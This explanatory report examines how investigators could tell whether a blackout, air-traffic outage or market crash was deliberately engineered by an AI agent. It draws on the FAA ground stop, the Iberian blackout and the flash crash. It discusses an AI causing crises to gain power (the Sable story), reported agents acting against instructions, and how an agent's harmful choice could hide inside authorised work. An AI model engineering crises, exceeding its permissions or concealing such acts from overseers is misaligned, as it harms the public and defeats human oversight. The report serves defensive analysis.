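# Attributing Crises in Complex Systems to Deliberate AI Action

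## The question investigators would have to answer

Attribution is a reasoned finding about who or what caused an event, on whose instructions and with what aim, stated with a degree of confidence. Investigators routinely attribute blackouts, market crashes, network outages and cyberattacks, and have long experience of telling accidents from sabotage by people. An AI system is now another possible culprit, because companies give real work to AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. Some writers on AI risk worry that a capable enough agent could deliberately cause a crisis that looks like an accident.

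An engineered crisis is one that an actor causes, worsens or knowingly allows in order to benefit from it. An AI system might engineer a crisis so that people come to rely on it, since people in a crisis give money, access and authority to whoever seems able to help.

A detailed version of the idea appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt AI development. Its middle section is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. According to Scott Alexander's 2025 review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Sable releases a virus that feels like a light cold and causes cancers a month later. People then give Sable huge amounts of computing power to look for cures, and use barely monitored AI across the economy to make up for lost labour.

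SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book, gives the details that would matter to an investigator. The virus emerges from a virology institute in San Francisco. The authorities arrest a researcher, who claims that he was trying to make a beneficial virus and that his AI had suggested it, but the logs contain repeated warnings from his AI model against the plan. A security monitor was distracted, some neighbours were playing bagpipes on a dare, and the researcher put his own symptoms down to stress. All of these details could appear in an ordinary accident report. Very little of the evidence points to Sable, and readers know Sable was responsible only because the narrator tells them.

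The story is fiction, and Yudkowsky and Soares add a coda calling its details speculative illustrations. Alexander, who takes the risk from AI seriously, found the plot needlessly dramatic. He thinks people would gradually hand AI systems control of the economy anyway because it would make economic sense, in which case an AI would not need a plague to gain that control. This is a fair objection to the story as a forecast, but it does less to settle whether anyone could recognise such an act if it happened.

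Nobody has publicly established a real case of an AI system engineering a crisis to gain influence. In March 2026, a commentary in Fortune (2026) listed three incidents involving AI agents from a three-week period. One agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, another bulk-deleted a Meta safety director's emails while she told it to stop, and a Chinese agent secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. These agents acted without permission or against instructions, but none of the incidents was a crisis, and none shows an agent trying to make people depend on it. Any judgement about how well investigators would cope therefore has to rely on evidence from ordinary failures, human sabotage and unauthorised acts like these.

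### Accidents without a culprit

Power grids, stock markets and air traffic control are sociotechnical systems, in which machines, people, rules and organisations work together. In this report, a crisis is a failure in such a system that causes or threatens serious harm and forces people to act before they understand it. Most crises can occur without anyone deliberately causing them, and the sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known explanation of why.

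In 1979 Perrow wrote a position paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and in 1984 he turned the argument into a book, *Normal Accidents*. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) restated his definition of a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe, but two or more failures interact in a way nobody expected and the result cascades through the system. He attributes the unexpected interaction to interactive complexity, which means that the parts affect one another along paths that no designer foresaw and no operator can follow at the time. He attributes the cascade to tight coupling, which means that the system has little slack. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book for people who work on patient safety, explains that a tightly coupled process, once started, has to finish within a certain period. Electricity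 grids have both properties. Supply must match demand from moment to moment, and when one line drops out its load shifts at once onto the lines around it.

*Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an analysis of an aviation example, points out that something has to start an accident, because complexity and coupling do not produce one on their own. Investigators therefore separate the trigger, the event that starts a failure, from the underlying conditions, the weaknesses that let it spread.

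*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that applies the lessons of past disasters to AI, draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson's work to argue that accidents can occur when no component has failed. For instance, two protective devices on a power grid can each work exactly as designed and together black out a city.

The size of a disaster is poor evidence that somebody meant it, because small faults can have enormous results. A bizarre chain of coincidences is also weaker evidence than it feels, since Perrow's theory predicts such chains in ordinary accidents. But a saboteur who understood the underlying conditions could cause a disaster with a small trigger, and investigators would then find the same real weaknesses that an accident would have exposed.

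Perrow used the label "normal accident" sparingly. He denied that it applied to Chernobyl and Fukushima, and he also attributed Bhopal and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill to management failure. At Fukushima, the operating company eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. So "ordinary failure" covers both accidents that happened despite everyone's best efforts and accidents that negligent people allowed to happen. Complexity and coupling made the negligent accidents worse but did not cause them.

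### Four explanations for one power cut

Suppose a region loses power on a hot evening, and the grid company uses an AI agent to plan maintenance and schedule reserve generation (power stations that stand by in case another one stops). Investigators would have to tell four explanations apart.

The crisis could be an ordinary failure that the AI agent had nothing to do with. For example, a power line might sag in the heat, touch a tree and shut off. A protective relay with out-of-date settings might then disconnect a second line, overloading the remaining lines.

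The power cut could be an AI malfunction or a side effect of what the agent was doing. The company told the agent to reduce the cost of reserve generation, and the agent reduced reserves so far that nothing could replace a power station when it stopped. The agent's choices caused the power cut, but the agent was not trying to cause it.

An attacker could have used an AI, for example by telling an agent to break into the control centre and open the circuit breakers. The agent may have done all the technical work, perhaps with methods the attacker couldn't have devised, but the aim was still the attacker's.

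Or the AI could have acted deliberately. The grid company's agent might take two important lines out of service for maintenance on the same hot day because its own processing represents the blackout as leading to a result it pursues. That result might be direct control of the switches, which the company had refused to give it. The agent could also foresee an overload from ordinary causes and deliberately withhold the forecast. "Deliberate" here describes how the system selected the act, and does not imply that the system is conscious or can bear moral blame. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) firmly denies that an AI can bear such blame.

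Researchers who classify AI risks use similar divisions. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built a database that by March 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They sort each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it and by whether the outcome was intentional. An "Other" category covers cases in which the cause was ambiguous or lay in the interaction between people and AI, and 21% of the risks they coded fell into it. Because the database records how writers describe possible harms, that figure is not a share of real incidents, which will probably be harder to classify than these tidy descriptions.

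These causes will also occur in combination. The agent that took out two lines could succeed only because the relay settings were already wrong. An attacker's agent might go well beyond what the attacker asked for. People can disagree even about whether an incident was an AI malfunction or a human mistake. Killoran and Park cite a February 2026 press report that blamed an AI coding tool for two outages at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, while Amazon called both incidents user error.

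The answer would change what people do next. After an ordinary failure, the grid company fixes relays and trims trees. If its agent acted deliberately, all of that agent's other work becomes suspect, as do other copies of the same model. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose that governments prepare for both intended and unintended crises. To show the risk of planning too narrowly, they cite the United States, where 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials drew from them.

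### What "on purpose" could mean

The claim that an AI caused a blackout on purpose combines three findings: that the AI chose the act, that it intended the harm, and that it wanted the harm for the influence the crisis would bring.

The agent that scheduled both lines for maintenance on one day chose the act if it knowingly picked that schedule, rather than producing it through a software fault or a misread date. It may have done so innocently, to save the maintenance crew a second trip. It intended the harm if it picked the schedule in order to cause the blackout. Even then, its motive could be something other than influence. An agent whose operators score it on how fast it restores power might cause a power cut in order to restore it, with no interest in running the grid.

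Existing definitions blur the middle step by treating harm that an agent predicted as harm that it aimed at. Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional when it arises as an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, separate intention of the action (acting knowingly, purposefully and without outside constraint) from intention of the outcome, which covers results the agent desired or predicted. But an agent that cut reserves to save money, having calculated that blackouts would become more likely, would in a sense have expected the harm while gaining nothing from it. To establish that a crisis was engineered, investigators would have to show that the harm was a means to an end.

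Each finding contains the one before it, so the evidence has further to go each time. In symbols, if *A* is "the AI chose the act", *B* is "it intended the harm" and *C* is "it wanted the harm for influence", then

$$P(A, B, C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B)$$

where the bar means "given that". With invented numbers, an inquiry might be 90% sure that the agent chose the schedule, think it 50% likely, given that, that the agent meant to cause a blackout, and think it 30% likely, given both, that it was after influence. The full accusation then stands at 13.5%, although its first part looks nearly certain. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same point about AI catastrophes in general: evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the whole of it, and catastrophic behaviour does not imply malevolent intention.

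Investigators can't rely on people's ordinary sense of causation to answer this question. Carro and Lagnado gave about 160 people stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how far the AI and its user had each caused the losses. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user at 82 and the AI at 62. When the user had only asked for money and the AI had picked the method, the AI's rating rose to 79.5. In a third version, the AI also chose the goal, reasoning that money would increase its influence in society, and its rating was 78.1, not significantly different from the second version. The ratings therefore depended on who had chosen the act and hardly at all on whether the AI was seeking influence. Participants were rating causation rather than motive, and they were told the facts, which no investigator will be. But if people are satisfied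 that an AI "did it", they may well treat the hardest part of the question as settled.

Killoran and Park argue that because modern AI systems are opaque, people tend to blame the AI, which is visible, and overlook the institutions behind it. A grid company with badly set relays would have good reason to welcome the theory that its software deliberately caused a failure.

### The order of the questions

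An investigation of the power cut would take its questions roughly in this order:

1. What happened? Investigators need the sequence of events, often to the fraction of a second: which line dropped out, and what followed.
2. What started it? They look for the trigger, and separately for the conditions that let the failure spread.
3. Which system acted? If an odd maintenance schedule was the trigger, it may have come from the company's agent, from another copy of the same model, from an intruder's agent, or from a person using the agent's password.
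4. Who directed it? The agent may have been following the company's instructions, or an attacker's, or nobody's.
5. Why? Only here do the three findings about purpose come in.

Investigators may return to earlier questions, for example by rechecking the timeline after finding a suspicious login. But the later answers depend on the earlier ones. If the timeline is wrong, the trigger will probably be wrong too, and a system's motive explains little if that system never touched the grid. Partial answers are still useful. A company that learns its agent scheduled both outages without instructions can remove its control over scheduling without knowing why it acted.

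Starting with the question of who gained from a crisis can mislead investigators about who caused it. In Perrow's account of the 2008 financial crisis, some hedge funds stood to profit from the collapse because they had bet against firms loaded with subprime mortgages. Perrow lists those same funds among the people who had warned of the collapse for years.

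## Reconstructing a failure of infrastructure

After a blackout or a network outage, evidence starts to disappear almost at once. Devices overwrite their oldest records with new ones, and engineers restoring service restart or replace equipment that may hold evidence. The first job is therefore to copy the logs and settings and set aside suspect hardware.

Investigators then have to correct the timestamps. A failure can cross a power grid in seconds, and each device timestamps its records using its own clock. If the clock at one substation runs four seconds slow, an effect there can appear to come before its cause. Investigators usually find an event that many devices recorded, such as a sudden dip in frequency, and shift each set of records until the timestamps for that event match. The US–Canadian task force on the North American blackout of August 2003 had to do this extensively because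 many of the recorders' clocks were not synchronized.

Once the clocks are aligned, investigators can write a sequence of events, a chronological list of what each device did that cites the record behind each entry and marks any gaps. They test suspect equipment in a laboratory, using its settings from the day of the failure, to see whether it malfunctions again. They also simulate the proposed sequence on a computer model of the whole system. If the model collapses in the same order and at about the same speed as the real system, the sequence is at least physically possible.

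Engineers can then rerun the model with one thing changed. In the power cut imagined earlier, they might correct the settings on the protective relay. If the simulated grid now stays up, the bad settings were necessary for the collapse. But several things can be necessary at once. The region would also have kept its power if the line had not sagged into the tree. Calling the line the trigger and the relay settings an underlying condition describes the part each played in the sequence, but doesn't establish which mattered more or who should pay.

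### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

On the afternoon of Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, stopped departures across the country. It was the third nationwide ground stop in 25 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026).

On 1 December, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress a preliminary account, reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, that traced the trouble back to 21 October. That day, a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, tried and failed to install a new device at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The technician returned on 13 November and struggled again, unaware that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was preventing the device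 from configuring itself. He eventually forced the change through, and a flood of signalling spread across the network from a backup copper line.

The FAA said the technical problem began at around 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that the network was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. Modern equipment would easily handle that load, but the FAA's older equipment became unstable. Radio and radar feeds became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Some frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m.

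Investigators had traced the flood to two possible sources, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the network stabilised after L3Harris blocked traffic from both. This is better evidence than timing alone because, much as in an experiment, the engineers removed the suspected source and the symptom went away. It doesn't explain why the equipment at those sites behaved as it did.

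Even the start time is uncertain. Thompson, in *DHS Chief Says FAA Outage Shows No Sign of Attack*, wrote that trouble surfaced first in Chicago, where a local broadcaster reported ground stops from 2:10 p.m. If that is Chicago time, it is 3:10 p.m. Eastern, twenty minutes before the FAA's start time of "around 3:30." Chicago may have had the first symptom of the outage or a separate equipment fault, or the FAA's time may be approximate. An investigator would need the device records to determine which explanation is right.

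### How soon officials dismissed an attack

While flights were still on the ground, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told reporters that there was no indication of an attack, but that officials were "not ruling out anything at this point" (The Straits Times, *US Homeland Security chief says no indication planes grounded by threat*). After the ground stop ended, a questioner asked whether he could be 100% certain that neither a cyberattack nor rogue AI had caused it. He could not be, but he thought the failure looked mechanical.

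The Tribune's *No evidence of cyberattack or rogue AI in FAA outage* reports that there was no suspicious online chatter, that nobody had claimed responsibility, and that investigators had found no "footprints" from an intruder. These are sensible first checks for a human attacker who wants publicity or has broken in from outside. They are much less useful for detecting an AI that caused a crisis to gain influence. Such a system would have no reason to claim responsibility, and if it already had legitimate access, it would not need to break in.

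Two days later, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy still hadn't completely ruled out a cyberattack, and the FBI was assisting (Ma, 2026, *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have hit the FAA*). Duffy suspected the router or its installation but said investigators were open to other explanations. The public heard within hours that there was no sign of an attack, but waited 18 days for a preliminary technical cause.

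According to Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop*, the network has no connection to the internet, so an attacker would need somebody inside an FAA facility. This is a stronger argument against a remote attack, but it doesn't rule out a person or software with authorized access.

Three days before the ground stop, the FAA had expanded an AI tool called SMART to all 22 centres. According to Thompson, it recommends changes to routes and schedules, and FAA specialists review every recommendation. More than two dozen lawmakers had asked the agency in October to suspend the rollout until it answered questions about safety and training. When reporters asked Mullin about the tool, he said officials were looking at it. It was reasonable to suspect SMART on the first afternoon because it was a recent change, but plenty of other things had also changed recently. The flood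 of traffic led investigators to the new network equipment, and Bedford's preliminary account attributed no part of the failure to SMART.

The FAA had a similar disruption in January 2023, when an outage in its system for alerting pilots to hazards stopped departures nationwide. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* reports that people feared a cyberattack then too, and that the FAA later found contract workers had deleted critical files. The agency concluded that they had done so by mistake.

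### One flood, several accounts of the cause

The main parties agreed that excess traffic had overwhelmed the network. They disagreed about what to call the cause.

L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. It said it had asked the router's manufacturer for a software modification. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), whose Juniper business made the newly installed device, said that nobody had asked it for an update. Cisco, which made the older routers, did not comment.

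HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, had already told a trade magazine that the device worked as configured (Burke, 2026, *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*). He said it was a simple bridge between old circuits and newer networks, not a router, and that multicasting, which sends the same data to many destinations, was switched on although the job did not require it. On this account, the question is who chose the settings.

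Bedford blamed a bad installation and a bad configuration, and said the result exposed a design flaw that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time" (quoted in Burke, 2026, in *L3Harris Technologies*). He presumably meant the faulty fibre, the forced configuration and the backup copper line. A day later Duffy told senators that the router was sound and the failure was "our vendor's error". He added that network monitoring had been inadequate and that the FAA should have supervised its contractor better. If Duffy is right, the ground stop was not a normal accident in Perrow's strict sense.

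Most of these accounts can be true together. A badly configured device can work exactly as configured, on a network that has a design flaw and older equipment that cannot cope with it. Each party emphasised the conditions that somebody else was responsible for, and each had money at stake. L3Harris earns roughly $1 billion a year from sustaining the network. The FAA and its parent department wanted $50 billion from Congress for modernisation and presented the ground stop as proof of the need. President Trump said that Congress now seemed "very receptive" to giving them the money. These incentives do not show that the government caused the failure deliberately.

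The parties also disagreed about access to the records. Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had yet to turn over the network logs from the day of the failure. The company told the Associated Press that it had given the FAA full access, and that officials had begun reviewing the logs at its headquarters on 14 November. Both statements appear in MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. They may both be true, since officials could review the logs at the company's headquarters without receiving a copy. But an agency that can only inspect records on site relies on the company to show it all of them, and L3Harris was a suspect. Laboratory tests also took place at an L3Harris site, although FAA staff ran them with the FBI present.

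Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate the contractor. His memo, quoted in ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026), mentioned potential misrepresentations about testing before deployment, installation, and network monitoring. L3Harris welcomed the investigation. In early December 2026, officials had a preliminary physical explanation and an open dispute about responsibility.

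### Other outages in the same week

The ground stop would probably have attracted less suspicion on its own, but in the same week JPMorgan Chase's services and Microsoft Outlook accounts suffered disruptions, and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. The magazine Mother Jones collected the explanations. JPMorgan blamed a software bug in its on-premises hardware and said the problem was unrelated to cyber activity. Microsoft blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade and said the problem was unrelated to "cyber or AI". The NSA had been applying software patches for a vulnerability that researchers had found with heavy help from AI, according to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

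Many people thought the outages were so strange that they must have a common cause. According to Mother Jones, they included Clayton and the Trump administration. But Mullin had said on the first day that he saw no reason to connect the FAA and Microsoft failures. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, argued that the public had been too quick to blame AI and that no single cause was apparent. It also cited reports that social media bots had been spreading theories that AI caused the outages.

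The separate explanations came from officials and from the companies concerned, and nobody has published a joint investigation of all of them. Some details also conflict. Cato attributed the banks' troubles to a rush of security patches, whereas JPMorgan described a software bug. (The two could overlap if a patch contained the bug, but JPMorgan did not say so.)

Outages with separate triggers can still share an underlying condition. Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI tools were finding vulnerabilities so fast that companies and agencies had to patch many systems at once, which strained networks not built for that pace. If so, AI would have contributed to some of the outages without any AI system attacking anything. This explanation fits the NSA case well but the FAA case badly, because L3Harris was replacing a copper line that was due to be discontinued. Unrelated failures can also happen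 in the same week by chance, so the cluster alone is weak evidence of a common culprit.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The FAA inquiry was only weeks old when Bedford testified. The best recent example of a blackout that engineers have studied for much longer is the one that cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal just after 12:30 pm on 28 April 2025. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026.

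The blackout was a voltage failure. A grid's voltage has to stay within a permitted band, and power stations help keep it there by supplying or absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth without doing useful work. In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid swung up and down during two periods, at 12:03 and 12:19. Operators calmed these oscillations by reducing exports to France and changing how they were using some lines, but these steps also raised the voltage.

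At 12:32:57 a transformer in the province of Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Within about twenty seconds more plants had disconnected across southern and western Spain, and the total loss passed 2,000 megawatts. Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage climbed further with each loss, and protective devices disconnected still more plants to prevent damage. The lines to France opened at 12:33:21, and three seconds later the Iberian system had collapsed, 27 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected. The panel described it as the first European blackout from a cascade driven by overvoltage.

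Investigators looked at sabotage separately from the physics of the blackout. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, said the day after the blackout that it had found no intrusion into its control systems. A judge at Spain's National Court opened an inquiry into possible computer sabotage anyway. In June 2025, the Spanish government reported that its cybersecurity specialists had examined records from the grid operator and the electricity companies and found no evidence of a cyberattack. They did find security weaknesses, but nearly any large system has some, and the specialists were looking for signs that somebody had used them.

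In its final report, the panel attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, including the oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and the rapid disconnection of generators. One underlying condition was that, under the rules, most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to ordinary power, so they did not adjust when the voltage changed.

The panel's task was technical, and it did not apportion legal responsibility. The parties continued to disagree about who was to blame. The Spanish government concluded that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few conventional power stations to control voltage that day, and that some of the scheduled ones had not absorbed as much reactive power as they should have. Red Eléctrica said there would have been no blackout if those stations had operated as required. The electricity companies blamed Red Eléctrica's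 planning.

In its factual report, the panel also could not explain some of the early plant disconnections, partly because it lacked good recordings from the plants. A relay mis-set by accident would have disconnected a plant at the same voltage as one mis-set deliberately, so the grid's measurements couldn't distinguish them without a history of the relay's settings. Nobody has produced evidence of deliberate mis-setting in Spain, and the security inquiry, rather than the 27-second sequence, makes it less likely.

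### When to stop looking

Any cause has causes of its own. The flood came from badly configured equipment, the technician forced the configuration through because of a fault he didn't know about, and an investigator could then ask why nobody had found the fault after the first failed visit. Investigators have to stop somewhere, and the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed in 1990 that they tend to stop when they reach a familiar kind of cause that they know how to fix.

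Stopping early has some merit. The FAA had disabled the broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices by 15 November, long before it identified a root cause, and waiting would have left the network exposed. The further back investigators go, the more they also tend to rely on sparse records and guesswork.

An investigation should continue past the first satisfying answer because that answer may be incomplete. AVweb's *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage* reports that on 14 November Duffy was asking whether the fault lay in the router or in L3Harris's work. An inquiry that had settled on a bad router that weekend might never have found the fibre fault or the design flaw. Stopping early is even more dangerous if the crisis was caused deliberately, because anyone who wanted it to pass for an accident would want investigators to stop at a familiar technical cause. A workable rule is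 to continue as long as the next answer could change what people do. Under that rule, if an inquiry found that an AI agent had chosen the setting that caused the failure, it would have to investigate why.

Hindsight distorts the search at every stage. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. He told some of them that the British had won, but asked them to answer as if they did not know. They still rated a British victory as far more likely than did people who had not been told the result.

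An investigator also knows the outcome. In Bedford's words, the technician "ultimately forced it through", which sounds reckless to anyone who knows that 12,000 cancelled flights followed. He was an Air Force veteran who had done this work many times, and the device would not configure. Judging him fairly would require knowing how often technicians force a difficult change through and nothing goes wrong. To someone already looking for a saboteur, the failed attempt of 21 October could also start to look like a rehearsal.

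The FAA's earlier record can mislead as well. In AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*, Senator Maria Cantwell asks why this installation brought down the network when 68 others had gone smoothly. It was a good question, and the combination of a fibre fault with a forced configuration is a plausible answer. But 68 successes are weaker reassurance than they sound. If every installation had carried an independent 2% chance of causing a flood, the chance of getting through 68 of them safely would have been

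$$0.98^{68} \approx 0.25$$

or about one in four. A clean record followed by a disaster is therefore poor evidence that somebody interfered with the last installation.

### Why somebody took the first step

The physical account of the FAA failure begins with an unsuccessful visit in October and ends with the blocking of two sites in November. Hardly any of it depends on the technician's intent. Even if he had wanted to disrupt air traffic, the old equipment would have become unstable in the same way and the same 17 centres would have lost reliable feeds.

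No official has suggested that the technician meant any harm, and there are good reasons to believe he did not. The work was routine and had an ordinary purpose, and a real fault that Bedford described explains his difficulty. But these reasons come from maintenance plans, the technician's history and the state of the fibre line, not from the flood of connection attempts. The contractors who deleted FAA files in 2023 were also authorized to use the system, and a deliberate deletion would have produced the same missing files.

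An AI agent with valid access would present the same difficulty. Suppose an agent had prepared the settings for the El Dorado device and left on a feature the job did not need. It might have copied the settings from another site, kept a default, or chosen the feature to cause an outage. Engineers could confirm in a laboratory that the feature contributed to the flood, but the device would behave the same way in all three cases.

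People rarely change important infrastructure without leaving authorisation records. A work order normally includes the reason for the job, the name of whoever approved it, and the login of whoever carried it out. Investigators can compare the work ordered with the work done. If an agent changed a setting on a device that no order covered, investigators would have a lead that the physical sequence could not have given them. Records from before the event are particularly useful because the people who made them did not yet have a failure to excuse.

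This is a strong reply, and it probably covers most crude sabotage. It is weaker when the harmful choice is part of a legitimate job. An order to replace a device authorises the replacement but may not specify every setting, so a harmful setting would look like part of the approved work. The records may also be held by a company that has its own reasons to prefer one explanation, as in the dispute over L3Harris's logs. And if an agent foresaw an overload and kept quiet, there would be no change whose authorisation investigators could check. They would have to find out whether the agent had computed the forecast, and the evidence would be in the agent's own records, if anyone had kept them.

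## Establishing the cause of a financial crash

Investigators of market crashes usually have better records than investigators of blackouts, because an electronic exchange timestamps every trade and stores the account on each side of it. But the sequence of events explains less in a market. A protective relay disconnects at a set voltage regardless of what raised it, whereas a trader who sees a price falling has to guess why, and may sell because she thinks other people know something she doesn't. The next trader then sees her sale as part of the fall. A fall at 2:44 may therefore depend on how thousands of people and programs interpreted the fall at 2:43, which exchanges don't record.

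Nobody can rerun a crash with one order removed. Engineers can simulate a power grid using the same physics that governs the real transformers, but economists simulating a market have to assume how each trader would have reacted if the order had never arrived, and the result depends largely on those assumptions.

Economists still disagree about what caused the best-studied example, the flash crash of 6 May 2010 in the United States. Trading programs did much of the buying and selling, but they were far simpler than today's AI agents, and nobody has shown that anyone wanted a crash.

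### The fall and the recovery

American share prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. Eastern time they began to fall much faster. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) says the Dow lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of it in the next fifteen. Others describe a fall lasting 20 minutes. The measured duration depends largely on the starting point chosen, because the index was already down several hundred points by mid-afternoon.

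*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and then rose 6.4% in the next 23. Trading volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 individual securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. Shares in Accenture, a large consulting firm, briefly sold for one cent.

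### One large sale

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash. Their joint staff report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), came out nearly five months after the crash, with a notice that the Commissions themselves expressed no view on its conclusions.

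The staff traced the crash to a mutual fund company that began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The company owned shares and wanted protection in case they fell. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

At first, high-frequency traders (firms whose programs trade very rapidly and hold little for long) bought many of the contracts, as did arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. Then the high-frequency traders began selling too. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the staff's figures for the worst moment. In 14 seconds, as high-frequency traders mostly passed the same contracts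 back and forth, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

All this trading raised the volume, and the program responded to higher volume by selling faster, a loop that *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) singles out as the source of the crash. A little algebra shows how strong such a loop can get. Suppose other traders would have traded *B* contracts a minute anyway, and each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading in total, counting the original sale and every resale. If the program's sales *S* settle at a steady rate, then

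$$S = 0.09\,(B + mS), \quad\text{so}\quad S = \frac{0.09\,B}{1 - 0.09\,m}$$

With no resales (*m* = 1), the program sells at about a tenth of *B*. It sells twice as fast as that if each contract changes hands six times, and nine times as fast if each changes hands ten times. If each changes hands more than eleven times, sales never reach a steady rate and grow every minute until something interrupts them.

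On the three previous days the market averaged about 99 contracts a second, and at that volume the real program would have needed well over two hours to sell everything. Instead, it sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, roughly five times as fast.

By 2:45:28, buyers' waiting orders had dropped below 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's computers then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to recover. As with the blocking of the two FAA sites, the recovery after the intervention is evidence about the cause. It suggests that rapid trading was worsening the fall, but it is only weak evidence of what started it.

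### Objections to the official account

Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* names the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund company in Kansas, and notes that it had made similar trades for decades. The firm had taken more than five hours to complete one earlier sale of that size, using a method that took account of price and time. The program's settings on 6 May could therefore explain why this sale went differently. But sales like this one did not normally cause a crash, so the state of the market that afternoon must be part of the explanation.

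CME, which runs the exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. That comparison is misleading because most of the volume came from traders who bought about as much as they sold, while the program only sold. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, a study of five crashes including those of 1929 and 1987, adjusts for how fast each market normally trades and concludes that sales that look small next to total volume could have produced falls this large.

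Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained the seller's trading records and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which execute at once at the best available price. This contradicted Nanex, a company that sells market data, which had argued that the seller never submitted orders that would execute immediately against waiting buyers. If Nanex had been right, the program's orders would have waited for buyers and could hardly have driven the price down.

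Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer a different explanation in *The flash crash*. The E-mini and SPY track the same index, so arbitrageurs normally keep their prices together, and a seller in one market can draw on buyers in both. Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that this link failed just before the crash, and that the stocks whose prices first diverged across exchanges were the first to crash. At one point, anyone trading in both markets could have gained more than 1% by buying E-minis and selling SPY, yet the price gap remained.

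The seller made most of its trades in the minutes after the link failed, when it could reach only the buyers in its own market. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, and Yueshen calls the seller a victim of the crash.

They describe their evidence as "suggestive", which seems right. Heavy selling could have scared off the arbitrageurs, in which case the broken link was part of the official sequence of events rather than a competing explanation. Aldrich and colleagues may have found part of the reason the link broke. They examined every order, including those that never traded, and WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* reports that they found a growing delay in published SPY prices, starting at about the same time as the crash. Arbitrageurs have good reason to stop trading on the difference between two prices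 when they can't trust one of them.

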